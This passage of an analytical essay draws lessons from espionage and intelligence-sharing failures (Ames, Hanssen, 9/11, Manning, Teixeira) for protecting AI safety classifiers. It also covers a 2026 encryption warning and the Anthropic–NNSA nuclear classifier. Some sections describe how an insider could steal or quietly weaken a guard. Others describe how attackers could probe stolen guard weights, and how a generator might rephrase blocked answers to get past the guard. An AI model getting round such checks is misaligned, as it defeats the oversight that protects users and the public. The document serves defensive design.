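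A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists, working under a court order, later concluded that Ivins's long history of mental problems should have barred him from holding a clearance and from working with dangerous pathogens, Lawfare reported. According to CBS News, the Army gave him a clearance in 2004, three years after the letters, and didn't require periodic reinvestigation until 2009. The panel knew what the government had accused him of, and knowing that makes old warning signs look clearer than they were. A strict rule against mental illness would also exclude many harmless scientists and discourage others from seeking treatment.

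Whoever sent the letters, security was patchy and many people had access to anthrax, according to reports that emerged in a lawsuit by a victim's family and that ProPublica described in *Secret Reports With Security Spotty Many Had Access to Anthrax*.

### Access logs and financial checks

Hanssen's searches for himself are the best argument for reviewing access logs. It's hard to think of an honest reason to look up the exact spots where a spy leaves packages, though an agent might look up his own name out of curiosity. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs thought an audit would "surely have flagged" him. Nobody ran that audit, but the commission's judgment is convincing.

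Recording searches takes little effort, but reviewing them takes staff, and the reviewers need to be independent. In 2003 the FBI still relied on the agents in charge of each case to check who had opened its files. Four years later, a follow-up by the inspector general found that system security had improved but the fixes were incomplete, according to GCN (2007), a government technology news outlet. Restricting access is a greater burden. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, some restrictions in the system Hanssen had exploited were slowing the investigation, so the FBI removed them.

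Financial checks have the best record in these cases, since bank records did most to expose Ames. Between 1985 and 1993 he spent at least $1.4 million, about four times his take-home pay. Hanssen told the commission that only a complete investigation of his finances could have uncovered him, according to Fox News' *U.S. Security Study FBI Fails to Require Money Disclosures by Agents*. He wasn't a neutral judge of his own case, and the searches would probably have exposed him too. But he did deposit KGB cash in a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

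Wealth alone was weak evidence against Ames because people inherit money. The match between his deposits and his meetings was much stronger. If an innocent person's cash deposit had a one in ten chance of falling just after a given meeting, five out of five would match by chance once in 100,000 times. A search through all 198 employees would then have only about a 0.2 percent chance of producing a false match.

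These checks invade people's privacy and can waste an investigator's time on an innocent inheritance. They also miss anyone who spies out of conviction, as Klaus Fuchs did.

### Two polygraph tests that Ames passed

A polygraph records bodily signs of stress while a person answers questions. Ames took the CIA's test in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying, and passed both times. In 1986 he reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He explained that he worried about such approaches because of his job, and the examiner accepted this. In 1991 he reacted to a question about hiding contacts with foreigners. The examiner followed standard practice by calling the test incomplete and asking him to come back. He passed four days later with a different examiner.

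The examiners who gave Aldrich Ames polygraph tests in 1991 knew that someone had raised questions about his money, but they hadn't seen the results of his background investigation, which had gone to the security office on the day of the first test. Several polygraph specialists later blamed examiners for being too friendly, since a person who doesn't fear detection may not react.

Letting people retake a test clears more honest people but also more spies, the same trade-off as in any two-stage check. Suppose, for illustration, that a test catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people. If everyone who fails gets a second try, and the two results are independent, an honest person's chance of passing rises from 90 to 99 percent and a spy's from 20 to 36 percent.

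A pass under this rule should only reduce suspicion. An investigator who thought there was a 30 percent chance that Ames was a spy should still have thought so at

(0.3 × 0.36) ÷ (0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.99) ≈ 13 percent

Instead, the investigators believed the polygraph and the background check gave him "a clean bill of health". Because of these results and a thin report from Colombia that seemed to confirm his in-laws' wealth, they shelved the inquiry in the autumn of 1991.

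Polygraphs may still deter people. Ames said he might not have started spying if he had known a test was coming the next year. Hanssen never had to take one. After Ames's arrest, some FBI managers proposed random tests, but their superiors refused, largely because of false positives. Their worry was reasonable, because at the same illustrative error rate, testing 10,000 honest employees once would flag 1,000 of them, and each could lose months of work or a career.

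### Two-person rules, rotation and outside audit

Under a two-person rule, nobody may do a sensitive task alone. The Ames and Hanssen cases support such a rule only indirectly. Both men did much of their damage unobserved, but none of the inspector general's 21 recommendations calls for a two-person rule. Ames's meetings with the Soviet diplomat show how the rule could fail. His own supervisor and a separate CIA office had both approved the meetings, and the FBI knew about them. When Ames stopped filing reports, the FBI asked for them two or three times and then stopped asking. Each office could assume that another was watching. A second person helps only if that person must actively agree before the work goes ahead, and requiring this roughly doubles the staff time for each protected step.

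Rotation means moving people between jobs so that nobody controls the same secrets for long and a successor may notice something wrong. Ames changed jobs often after 1989, which mostly gave him more to steal. A brief appointment to a promotion panel gave him the personnel records of every CIA operations officer at one grade. Hanssen went back to units he had left, logged on to their computers and took more secrets. Rotation therefore needs to end a person's old access on the day they move. Rotation also wastes expertise, which is a serious drawback when only a few people understand the subject.

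Outsiders helped catch Ames. The CIA members of the 1991 team knew many of the suspects and judged them partly by "vibes", while the FBI members mostly asked who had seen the lost cases. In the later search for Hanssen, the FBI led and the CIA was never an equal partner, so nobody forced the FBI to look for the spy among its own staff. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that officials from other agencies take turns in a senior job in the FBI's counterespionage section.

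An outside audit means telling more people the secret, and CIA officers had worried about opening their agency to the FBI. Management also has to act on the results. Earlier reviews had pointed out many of the FBI's weaknesses, but the bureau hadn't fixed them.

### Protecting an AI guard from its own team

Stealing from a guard team would be easier than stealing from the CIA in 1985, because a thief could copy computer files without removing the originals or carrying out any paper. Ames had to carry bags of paper past the door, although the CIA had stopped its random exit searches because they were inconvenient. Hanssen once took a top secret volume to his car, photographed it and put it back, so nothing was missing from the shelf.

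The guard is also much smaller than the generator, so it is quicker to steal. Suppose a company limits each employee to sending one gigabyte of data a day outside its network. Stealing a generator with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take 2,000 days. Stealing a guard with 8 billion parameters would take 16 days. A set of 200,000 labeled examples, each 2,000 characters long, is 0.4 gigabytes, so a thief could take it in one day. Someone might be able to memorize the written rules. A limit on outgoing data therefore protects the generator well but does very little to protect the dangerous examples, which a thief might want most.

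A thief who steals the examples gets much of the hazard knowledge, already sorted by danger. A thief who steals the guard's weights can test attacks on it in private, as often as they like, so limits on suspicious accounts no longer help. The developer would have to retrain the guard and assume that some attacks still work. In the meantime, a generator that lacks the hazard knowledge would limit the harm. If the developer instead keeps the knowledge in a removable module, as Roland and colleagues propose, an insider who controls the servers might only have to switch the module on.

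An insider could also weaken the guard without taking anything. Guard staff decide which flags are false alarms, much as Ames decided which sources were genuine. Someone who relabels a few hundred dangerous examples as harmless could open a gap that looks like an ordinary effort to reduce false alarms for biologists. The developer could require a second person to approve changes to labels and rules, and could repeat the outside audit on unseen prompts for every new version.

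Misuse will be harder to spot in the logs than at the FBI because attacking the guard system is part of the team's job. Hanssen's excuse that he was demonstrating a weakness would be true for most of these staff on most days. If they have to register each planned attack in advance and run it on a separate copy of the system, an unregistered attack will be easy to spot.

Dividing the examples by subject would reduce what one person can take, since a virologist doesn't need the nuclear examples. The developer can also mark each person's copy. If ten places in a file can each use either of two harmless wordings, there are

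2¹⁰ = 1,024

different versions, enough to give everyone on a large team a unique one. A leaked copy would then point to the account it came from, although two people who compared their copies could find the marks.

Personal checks on staff would probably work less well than they did for governments. American law bars most private employers from using polygraphs. Financial checks are legally easier, but an AI researcher who suddenly buys a house in cash may just have sold shares. Most of the protection therefore has to come from controlling and recording what people do with the files. Someone outside the guard team should review those records and keep the details of any investigation on a system the team can't search.

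## September 11 and warnings that stay with the few who know

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The CIA had known about two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, for about twenty months. The FBI, which could have searched for them inside the United States, began looking only two weeks before the attacks. Spies within the agencies had given officials good reason to share secrets with few people, but a warning doesn't help unless it reaches someone who can act on it.

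### What the CIA knew about two hijackers

In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, and learned that he had a US visa. Hazmi was traveling with him. The CIA lost both men in Bangkok days later and made little effort to find them again, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. The CIA also didn't add Mihdhar to the State Department's watchlist, which would have alerted embassies and border officers. An FBI employee on loan to the CIA drafted a message telling the FBI about the visa, but a CIA officer put it on hold and it never went out.

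In March 2000 a cable reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on January 15. Several people in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit opened it and did nothing, and the officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work. The information was not closely held inside the CIA, where 50 to 60 people read at least one of the cables about the two men's travel.

That October, al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen, killing 17 sailors, and the FBI opened a criminal investigation. In January 2001, an informant shared by the FBI and the CIA looked at a photograph from Kuala Lumpur and was 90 percent certain that it showed Khallad. The identification linked Mihdhar to a man who had helped direct the bombing. An FBI agent was also working with the informant but didn't speak his language, and the CIA officer usually didn't translate. The CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that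 the FBI never received. The agent and the officer were friends, and the commission used the case to show that information can go unshared even where there is goodwill.

On June 11, 2001, analysts from both agencies met the FBI's Cole investigators in New York. An FBI analyst, whom the commission gives the pseudonym "Jane", showed the agents three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs, and they asked why anyone had been following these men. Jane had found reports from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents would have recognized from an earlier case. She withheld the reports because they carried a notice forbidding her to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission.

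"Dave" from the CIA knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he volunteered nothing. He later said he wasn't authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he'd had the answers. Two days later Mihdhar got a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

### How the FBI read "the wall" in August 2001

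A 1978 law lets the FBI wiretap suspected foreign spies and terrorists with warrants from a special court. These warrants require less evidence of a crime than ordinary ones do. In 1995 the Justice Department limited how intelligence investigators could work with prosecutors, to keep prosecutors from using the warrants to build criminal cases. Officials called the limits "the wall". The rules covered dealings between FBI agents and prosecutors, but FBI staff gradually began applying them between agents on intelligence cases and agents on criminal ones.

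That summer "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, was rereading the Kuala Lumpur files in her free time at a colleague's request. On August 21 she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and immediately saw what it meant. The next day immigration officials told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. Both men went on the watchlist on August 24, when they were already in the United States. Jane's request for a search reached the FBI's New York office on August 28. She had marked it "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond.

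One of the Cole agents read the request and wanted to join the search. Jane replied that the wall kept him out because he worked on criminal cases. She also thought he had to destroy his copy, since it contained NSA information. After consulting the FBI's lawyers, she told him that if the FBI found Mihdhar, only intelligence agents could be present at the interview. The agent wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die".

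The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules. The agent could have looked for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case, and the NSA had already agreed to let him have its information. Instead the search went to one other agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. That agent checked New York records and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form, then sent a request to Los Angeles on September 11.

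### Why secrecy was probably not the main cause

The table separates the legal restrictions from the misread rules and the ordinary failures to pass things on.

| Date | Information that didn't get through | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Mihdhar's US visa | The CIA didn't tell the FBI or use the watchlist, though it could have done both |
| March 2000 | Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles | CIA staff read the cable and took no action |
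| January 2001 | The informant's identification of Khallad | Nobody translated, and the details stayed in internal CIA reports |
| June 2001 | NSA reports on Mihdhar | A formal restriction that the Justice Department could have waived |
| June 2001 | The visa and the flight, again | Dave thought he couldn't answer FBI questions, and nobody asked |
| August 2001 | The search request, for use by criminal agents | FBI staff misread the wall |

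Only the NSA reports fell under a formal legal restriction, and Jane could have asked for permission to share them. The law still did some indirect harm because such complicated rules made refusing to share look like the safe choice.

The FBI's own performance is the best argument against blaming secrecy. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the bureau had no effective program for analyzing intelligence and was poorly organized to pass it on. The bureau missed at least five chances to learn about the hijackers, according to CBS News' *Report Details FBI's 9/11 Missteps*. Even when it had the names, it searched "without much urgency or priority", according to the inspector general, as quoted in Dawn. Salon (2004) reported that the commission's staff listed limited sharing as only one of several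 weaknesses, along with poor training and too little money, and said the FBI lacked an adequate ability "to know what it knew".

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The memo was addressed to managers in the units that dealt with such threats, but they didn't see it until after the attacks. In August the FBI's Minneapolis office had immigration officers arrest Zacarias Moussaoui, who barely knew how to fly but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. George Tenet, the head of the CIA, heard about the case in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Tenet had wider access to secrets than almost anyone and had spent the summer warning that an attack was coming, but he saw no connection between the case and al-Qaeda.

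According to the 9/11 Commission's chapter *Foresight — and Hindsight*, the CIA's counterterrorism center had never listed the signs that would point to an attack with aircraft, such as terrorists training to fly large jets, so nobody was watching for those signs when they appeared. The commission also found no intelligence document before 1999 that described al-Qaeda as an organization, although it had existed since 1988. More sharing would have sent more reports to analysts who didn't know what to look for, and the FBI had very few analysts. Its head of counterterrorism wished he'd had 500 analysts working on bin Laden instead of two.

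Sharing the information in June could still have made a difference. The New York agents knew al-Qaeda well and would have had three months to search instead of two weeks. Hazmi and Mihdhar were using their real names. The commission thought that a better search might have found them, with luck as well as skill, and that simply detaining them could have derailed the plot.

### From need to know to need to share

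Congress loosened the wall between intelligence agents and prosecutors within weeks of the attacks, and in 2002 an appeals court confirmed that the two could work together. The commission went further in its final recommendations. It argued that need-to-know rules rest on the assumption that the risk of a leak outweighs the benefit of wider sharing, and that this assumption no longer made sense. It wanted a "need-to-share" culture, in which agencies would feel a duty to make information available because taxpayers had paid for it. A 2004 law created a Director of National Intelligence to bring the agencies together, and by 2009 the director's rules referred to a "responsibility to provide".

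Under need-to-know, an analyst who wants a report has to justify the request, but a duty to share requires the agency that holds the report to justify withholding it. This change helps most with information that people don't know to ask for, like Mihdhar's visa.

Its cost grows with the number of readers. If n people can read a secret and each independently has a chance p of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

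1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reader has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 0.5 percent with 5,000 readers and about 39 percent with 500,000. Vetting can lower each reader's chance of leaking, but probably not by enough to make up for a hundred times as many readers.

### The Manning and Teixeira leaks

Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad, had access to SIPRNet, the military's network for information classified up to Secret. Hundreds of thousands of people could use the network, and the State Department had made its diplomatic cables available there as part of the push for sharing. Manning copied files onto a disc labeled as Lady Gaga music, and in 2010 gave the website WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents, including about 250,000 cables from embassies around the world. An analyst in Iraq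 needed reports on Iraq but had little need for cables from everywhere else.

The State Department then took its cable database off SIPRNet, so soldiers with a good use for the cables lost access too. The Pentagon stopped most classified computers from writing to discs and memory sticks, and required a second person for many of the remaining transfers. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies that handle secrets to set up programs for detecting insider threats. The leak shows how much one person could take when nobody limited bulk copying. It doesn't prove that the cables should never have been shared so widely, since Robert Gates, the defense secretary, thought the consequences for foreign policy were "fairly modest".

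Jack Teixeira had a different kind of access because he maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, a job that required a Top Secret clearance. He used his access to read intelligence on the war in Ukraine and other subjects, and from 2022 he shared it with friends on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. At first he typed out passages, and later he posted photographs of printed pages, so the controls on discs introduced after Manning's leak did not stop him.

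The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had caught Teixeira looking at intelligence he didn't need and told him to stop, but didn't report him properly. His unit had also invited its computer staff to weekly intelligence briefings to explain why the network mattered. Feynman did something similar at Los Alamos, where young soldiers worked faster after he told them the purpose of their work. The inspector general judged that the briefings told the staff more than they needed to know and made it harder to question anyone's need to know. Explaining the mission was reasonable, but a general description would have served as well as classified detail.

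After Teixeira's arrest in April 2023, the Pentagon cut its distribution lists for sensitive briefings. It also ordered tighter control of Top Secret documents and better detection of phones and other devices in secure rooms. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. The earlier information-sharing reforms explain less of Teixeira's leak than of Manning's, because someone has to maintain a secret network even if very few people are allowed to read its contents.

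### What a tear line keeps back

On July 5, 2001, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator had the CIA brief immigration, aviation, customs and other officials about the al-Qaeda threat. Those present recalled being told not to pass the information on, although a White House official remembered the instruction as less strict. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary to send to her field offices but never received one.

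A tear line is meant for this situation. An intelligence report gives the full account at the top, and below a marked line it repeats the useful part without the secrets, so that the reader can tear off the lower half and send it on. Here is an invented example:

> TOP SECRET. A clerk at the shipping firm Marlin, who has reported reliably since 2019, photographed the cargo list of the freighter Halcyon on March 3. Forty crates listed as tractor parts contain stolen rifles. The ship reaches Rotterdam on March 12.
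>
> TEAR LINE
>
> FOR CUSTOMS USE. The freighter Halcyon, due in Rotterdam around March 12, is probably carrying stolen weapons in crates declared as machinery. Open these crates before releasing them. Report any weapons to the duty officer within the hour.

The lower half keeps the ship, the date and the action to take, but leaves out the clerk, the firm and the photograph. It also changes "tractor parts" to "machinery" and drops the number of crates, because the smugglers would know from the exact details that someone had seen the list. It reduces the clerk's record of reliability to the word "probably", so a customs officer has to trust the writer's judgment. If officers open crates on only one ship, the smugglers may suspect the clerk anyway, so the officers would be wise to inspect a few other ships too.

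Removing too much detail can ruin a warning. On August 6, 2001, President Bush received a CIA article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". A version for a wider group of officials went out the next day under the same title, but it left out the references to hijackings, possible surveillance of buildings in New York, and the FBI's roughly 70 related investigations. These officials learned that bin Laden wanted to attack the United States, which they mostly knew already, but did not get the details that might have suggested where to look.

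### The encryption warning of December 2026

Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and most other internet traffic. Many current methods depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. The switch to these replacements was already under way when the warning came. The NSA, which protects the government's secret communications and intercepts foreign ones, had announced new measures for its most sensitive networks on September 30 (NSA (2026)).

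By then a few people knew of a more urgent reason to hurry. In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) traces the matter to private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it, and the matter stayed secret for months.

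*NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that Anthropic had put such research on hold by October and that Google's had nearly stopped by November. On November 30, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break encryption. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to a passage quoted in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026).

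The NSA (2026) issued the public warning on December 2. It told owners of national security networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch, and said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it added that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the faster switch the same day.

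On December 5 the two AI companies gave a few more details in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings. They also decided to make the switch in their own systems several years earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027.

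VandeHei writes that the companies haven't cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. This fits the joint statement, since a weakness can greatly reduce the work needed to break a code and the attack can still require a lot of computing power.

### What outsiders could do and check

The December warning works much like a tear line. The NSA advised network owners to list every use of encryption, buy equipment that supports the new standards, and start with hardware that will be hard to update later. Owners can do all this without knowing which old method is weak, because the replacement is the same in every case. If no replacement had existed, outside cryptographers would have needed the details to start designing one, and the case for withholding those details would have been much weaker.

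Without details, though, owners couldn't easily tell which systems to fix first or how much disruption to accept. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, observed that some readers took the warning to mean that all encryption was broken, others that everything was fine, and others that it depended. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed. He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves, the two main families of older methods, were both affected. He then retreated to "follow the NSA guidelines", according to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*.

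Some readers connected the warning to the wrong research. On November 30 Anthropic had published theoretical results on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's advice as following from that work, but the companies later said it was unrelated. Anyone who believed the connection would have had a reason to distrust the new standards they were supposed to adopt.

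Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the silence also encourages a rushed upgrade, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. NIST's December 3 statement named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the private findings. Soghoian understands that the experts who know more have promised to keep quiet. Their silence left the NSA to do the explaining, and many cryptographers distrust the NSA because it also breaks codes.

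Outsiders could still infer a lot from the NSA's advisory. Valsorda (2026) published a detailed reading, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, within hours. The NSA had described the discoveries as a threat "alongside" quantum computers, so the new attack probably runs on ordinary ones. It told owners to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The curves to look for therefore included P-256 and the other 256-bit curves that secure much of the internet. The NSA didn't single out RSA and even allowed it as a stopgap. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

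The best general attack known on an ordinary elliptic curve takes about the square root of the number of possible keys:

256-bit curve: √(2²⁵⁶) = 2¹²⁸ steps

384-bit curve: √(2³⁸⁴) = 2¹⁹² steps

Suppose, for illustration, that a new method cut the exponent by three-eighths. Breaking the smaller curve would then take 2⁸⁰ steps, which a very rich attacker might manage, and breaking the larger one would take 2¹²⁰, which would still be out of reach. A weakness like this would explain why the NSA tolerated the larger curves for a while, though a real weakness might not scale so neatly.

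Valsorda's inference is plausible but unconfirmed. Garrett points out that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each kind, so leaving a method off its list doesn't mean it is weak. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that none of the flagged methods had been approved for national security systems. Soghoian reports secondhand that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. If Valsorda is right, the guidance revealed to any careful reader, including hostile ones, which method was weak, and only the means of attack stayed secret.

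Outsiders could not confirm the findings themselves. A company can sometimes prove it has an attack by publishing the solution to a well-known test problem, but this reveals which kind of encryption is weak, and it works only if the attack is practical to run. Publishing a hash of the written findings reveals almost nothing and lets the company prove later what it knew and when, but it can't show in the meantime that the findings are correct.

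Access to hazard knowledge may become more formally restricted. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and limits on what commercial users can discover. Faisal reports that the agency also wants to see significant findings first. Such rules would make leaks less likely, but fewer people would be able to say that a public warning is too weak or too late.

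### What to pass on when a guard blocks something

Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. A guard that blocked only questions about the weak method could reveal which method is weak, in the same way as the NSA's list. As with the number of detonators in a weapon, the guard should treat every candidate alike, including the older methods its developers think are sound, even though this will annoy a larger number of honest cryptographers.

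The generator needs some explanation too. If it receives only an error, it may rephrase the blocked answer and try again, especially in a long task it is doing on its own. But users can often get a generator to repeat what it has just read, so the developer should assume that anything the guard sends the generator will reach the user. A safe message would include the broad subject, the part of the task to drop, and an instruction not to attempt that part another way. The guard should keep the details of why that part is dangerous in its own records, which the generator can't read.

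The customs half of the invented report is a good model for what to tell the user. An honest biologist needs to know that a safety check stopped the answer, roughly which subject triggered it, whether the rest of the request can go ahead, and how to appeal or apply for verified access. When a planned experiment could hurt someone by accident, the message should also include instructions, such as stopping before the next step and talking to the laboratory's biosafety officer. These instructions are useful even without the reason, just as network owners could replace their encryption without knowing the flaw.

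Other developers are the easiest to forget, because a guard's job seems finished once it has blocked the exchange. An attack that works on one company's guard may well work on another's, and the second company can't ask about an attack it doesn't know exists. So the first company has to volunteer the warning, which Dave did not do in New York. A short notice could describe the general type of attack, when it appeared, how to test for it and what fixed it. The working prompts could go separately to a few named people at each company.

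A shared library of successful attacks, open to all safety staff at every company, would be more convenient, but it would recreate the conditions of Manning's leak. Giving access to three people at each company instead of fifty would cut the risk of a leak by about 94 percent, and limiting bulk downloads would reduce how much any one of them could take.

Each notice also needs a deadline and a named person at the receiving company who must reply. The FBI's New York office had Mihdhar's name two weeks before the attacks, but the message gave it a month to act.

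## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the US nuclear weapons agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, knows which facts would help someone build a bomb. Anthropic wanted to keep its Claude models from giving that help, but the agency couldn't simply share its secrets with a private company. In 2025 they settled on something like a tear line, in which the agency wrote a list of warning signs that company staff could read, and the company turned the list into a guard.

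### How the agency and the company divided the knowledge

The NNSA started by testing Claude itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the agency's experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, testing whether it would help someone misuse nuclear technology. A pilot program running until February 2025 extended the tests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. This mattered because an expert's question can itself reveal a secret, and on the ordinary service that question would reach the company's servers. Anthropic disclosed none of the findings at the time, so the public couldn't tell whether Claude had told the testers anything useful.

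After a year of this testing, the NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators to distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed company staff to see it, but doesn't say which level. Since the company also planned to share its approach with rival developers, the list is probably unclassified or close to it.

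Anthropic's staff built a classifier from the list. They then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of new ones, some concerning and some harmless. They ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The agency had secrets to protect, and Anthropic didn't want to show the government its users' conversations. Synthetic prompts let them build the classifier without sharing either.

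| Protected information | Who held it | What the other side received |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons secrets | NNSA | Risk indicators, example prompts and verdicts on labels |
| Users' conversations | Anthropic | Synthetic prompts and the classifier's scores |

This left Anthropic's staff with a set of rules but not all the reasons behind them, which is roughly what the colonel at Oak Ridge wanted for the plant workers. They could recognize what the list described but might not know how to extend it to a case the NNSA hadn't thought of. Checking the labels helped, because the agency's corrections showed the staff where they had misread a rule. But each correction also revealed a little about the secrets, so the agency had to be as careful with its verdicts as with the list, for the same reason that a warhead inspector should get only a limited number of measurements.

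### What the August 2025 scores mean

Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

These percentages are enough to estimate how many prompts of each kind there were. The classifier got 3.8 percent of all the prompts wrong and missed 5.2 percent of the dangerous ones. If every error was a miss, then

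share of prompts that were dangerous = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73 percent

In a set of 300, that means about 219 dangerous prompts and 81 harmless ones. This is an inference, but it agrees with what Anthropic published. According to the caption to its chart of the results, all the harmless prompts were correctly labeled, so the errors were dangerous prompts that the classifier missed. The published percentages are also possible with whole numbers of prompts. For example, a set of 316 prompts, with 12 misses among 231 dangerous prompts and no errors on 85 harmless ones, gives exactly those percentages after rounding.

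Eighty or so harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless conversations, the chance that it makes no mistakes on 81 of them is

(1 − f)⁸¹

This chance stays above 5 percent until f reaches about 3.6 percent, so a guard that wrongly flags nearly one harmless nuclear conversation in 25 could still have got a perfect score. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the system wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the test couldn't show that much. To rule out a false positive rate above 0.1 percent with the same confidence, the company would have needed a perfect score on about 3,000 harmless prompts. Even a rate that low could leave most flags wrong in real use, because dangerous requests are much rarer there than in the test, as the search of the archives showed.

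The recall figure is based on more prompts. With 12 misses in 231, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall is about 91 to 97 percent, provided that real attempts resemble the test prompts. They may well differ, because Anthropic describes its synthetic prompts as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and a person seeking help with a bomb has good reason to make the request unclear.

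The overall accuracy of 96 percent, which the company put at the top of its announcement, is the least informative of the three numbers because it depends on the mix of prompts. If d is the share that are dangerous and the classifier makes no false alarms,

accuracy = 0.948 × d + (1 − d)

The classifier's accuracy is 96.2 percent on Anthropic's test, where 73 percent of the prompts are dangerous. Its accuracy would be 99.5 percent if only 10 percent were dangerous. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 27 percent accurate on Anthropic's test and almost 100 percent accurate on ordinary traffic.

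These figures are easy to mix up. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported that the tool had labeled 5.2 percent of harmless conversations as harmful, then corrected this to 5.2 percent of harmful conversations labeled as benign. The first version would have meant a nuisance for engineering students, while the second means that the tool missed about one in 19 harmful conversations.

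Axios also reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. The company may have kept separate prompts for the final test. If it didn't, the scores partly measure how well the classifier had learned those particular prompts, and several rounds of corrections would have fitted it to them more closely. Anthropic called the testing preliminary.

### Dangers missing from the list

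The prompts came from the NNSA's examples, so the test measured how well the classifier recognized dangers that the agency had already chosen to describe. Even a much larger set of prompts written in the same way would not have shown whether it recognized other dangers. An expert who checks the labels will notice a mislabeled prompt, but may not notice that a whole type of prompt is missing.

Let c be the share of real dangerous requests that the indicators cover, r₁ the recall on those requests, and r₂ the recall on the rest. Then

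overall recall = c × r₁ + (1 − c) × r₂

Suppose, for illustration, that the indicators cover 80 percent of dangerous requests and that the classifier catches only 20 percent of the others by luck. Its overall recall would be

0.8 × 0.948 + 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 80 percent

The published test would still have given 94.8 percent.

The NNSA may have left some dangers off the list on purpose, because naming them would have revealed too much. It could still test whether the classifier catches them without telling Anthropic what they are. The agency's experts would write prompts based on their secret knowledge, run a frozen copy of the classifier in their secure environment, and report only how many prompts it caught. Anthropic would learn from a low score that the list had gaps, but not where they were. The agency would then have to decide whether closing a gap was worth revealing another indicator.

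### Testers who didn't know the classifier was on

Anthropic's red-teamers also gave the classifier a blind test. They were running routine attacks on the company's systems with deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know the nuclear classifier was in use, so they couldn't have picked prompts to make it look good. The classifier flagged their prompts as potentially harmful.

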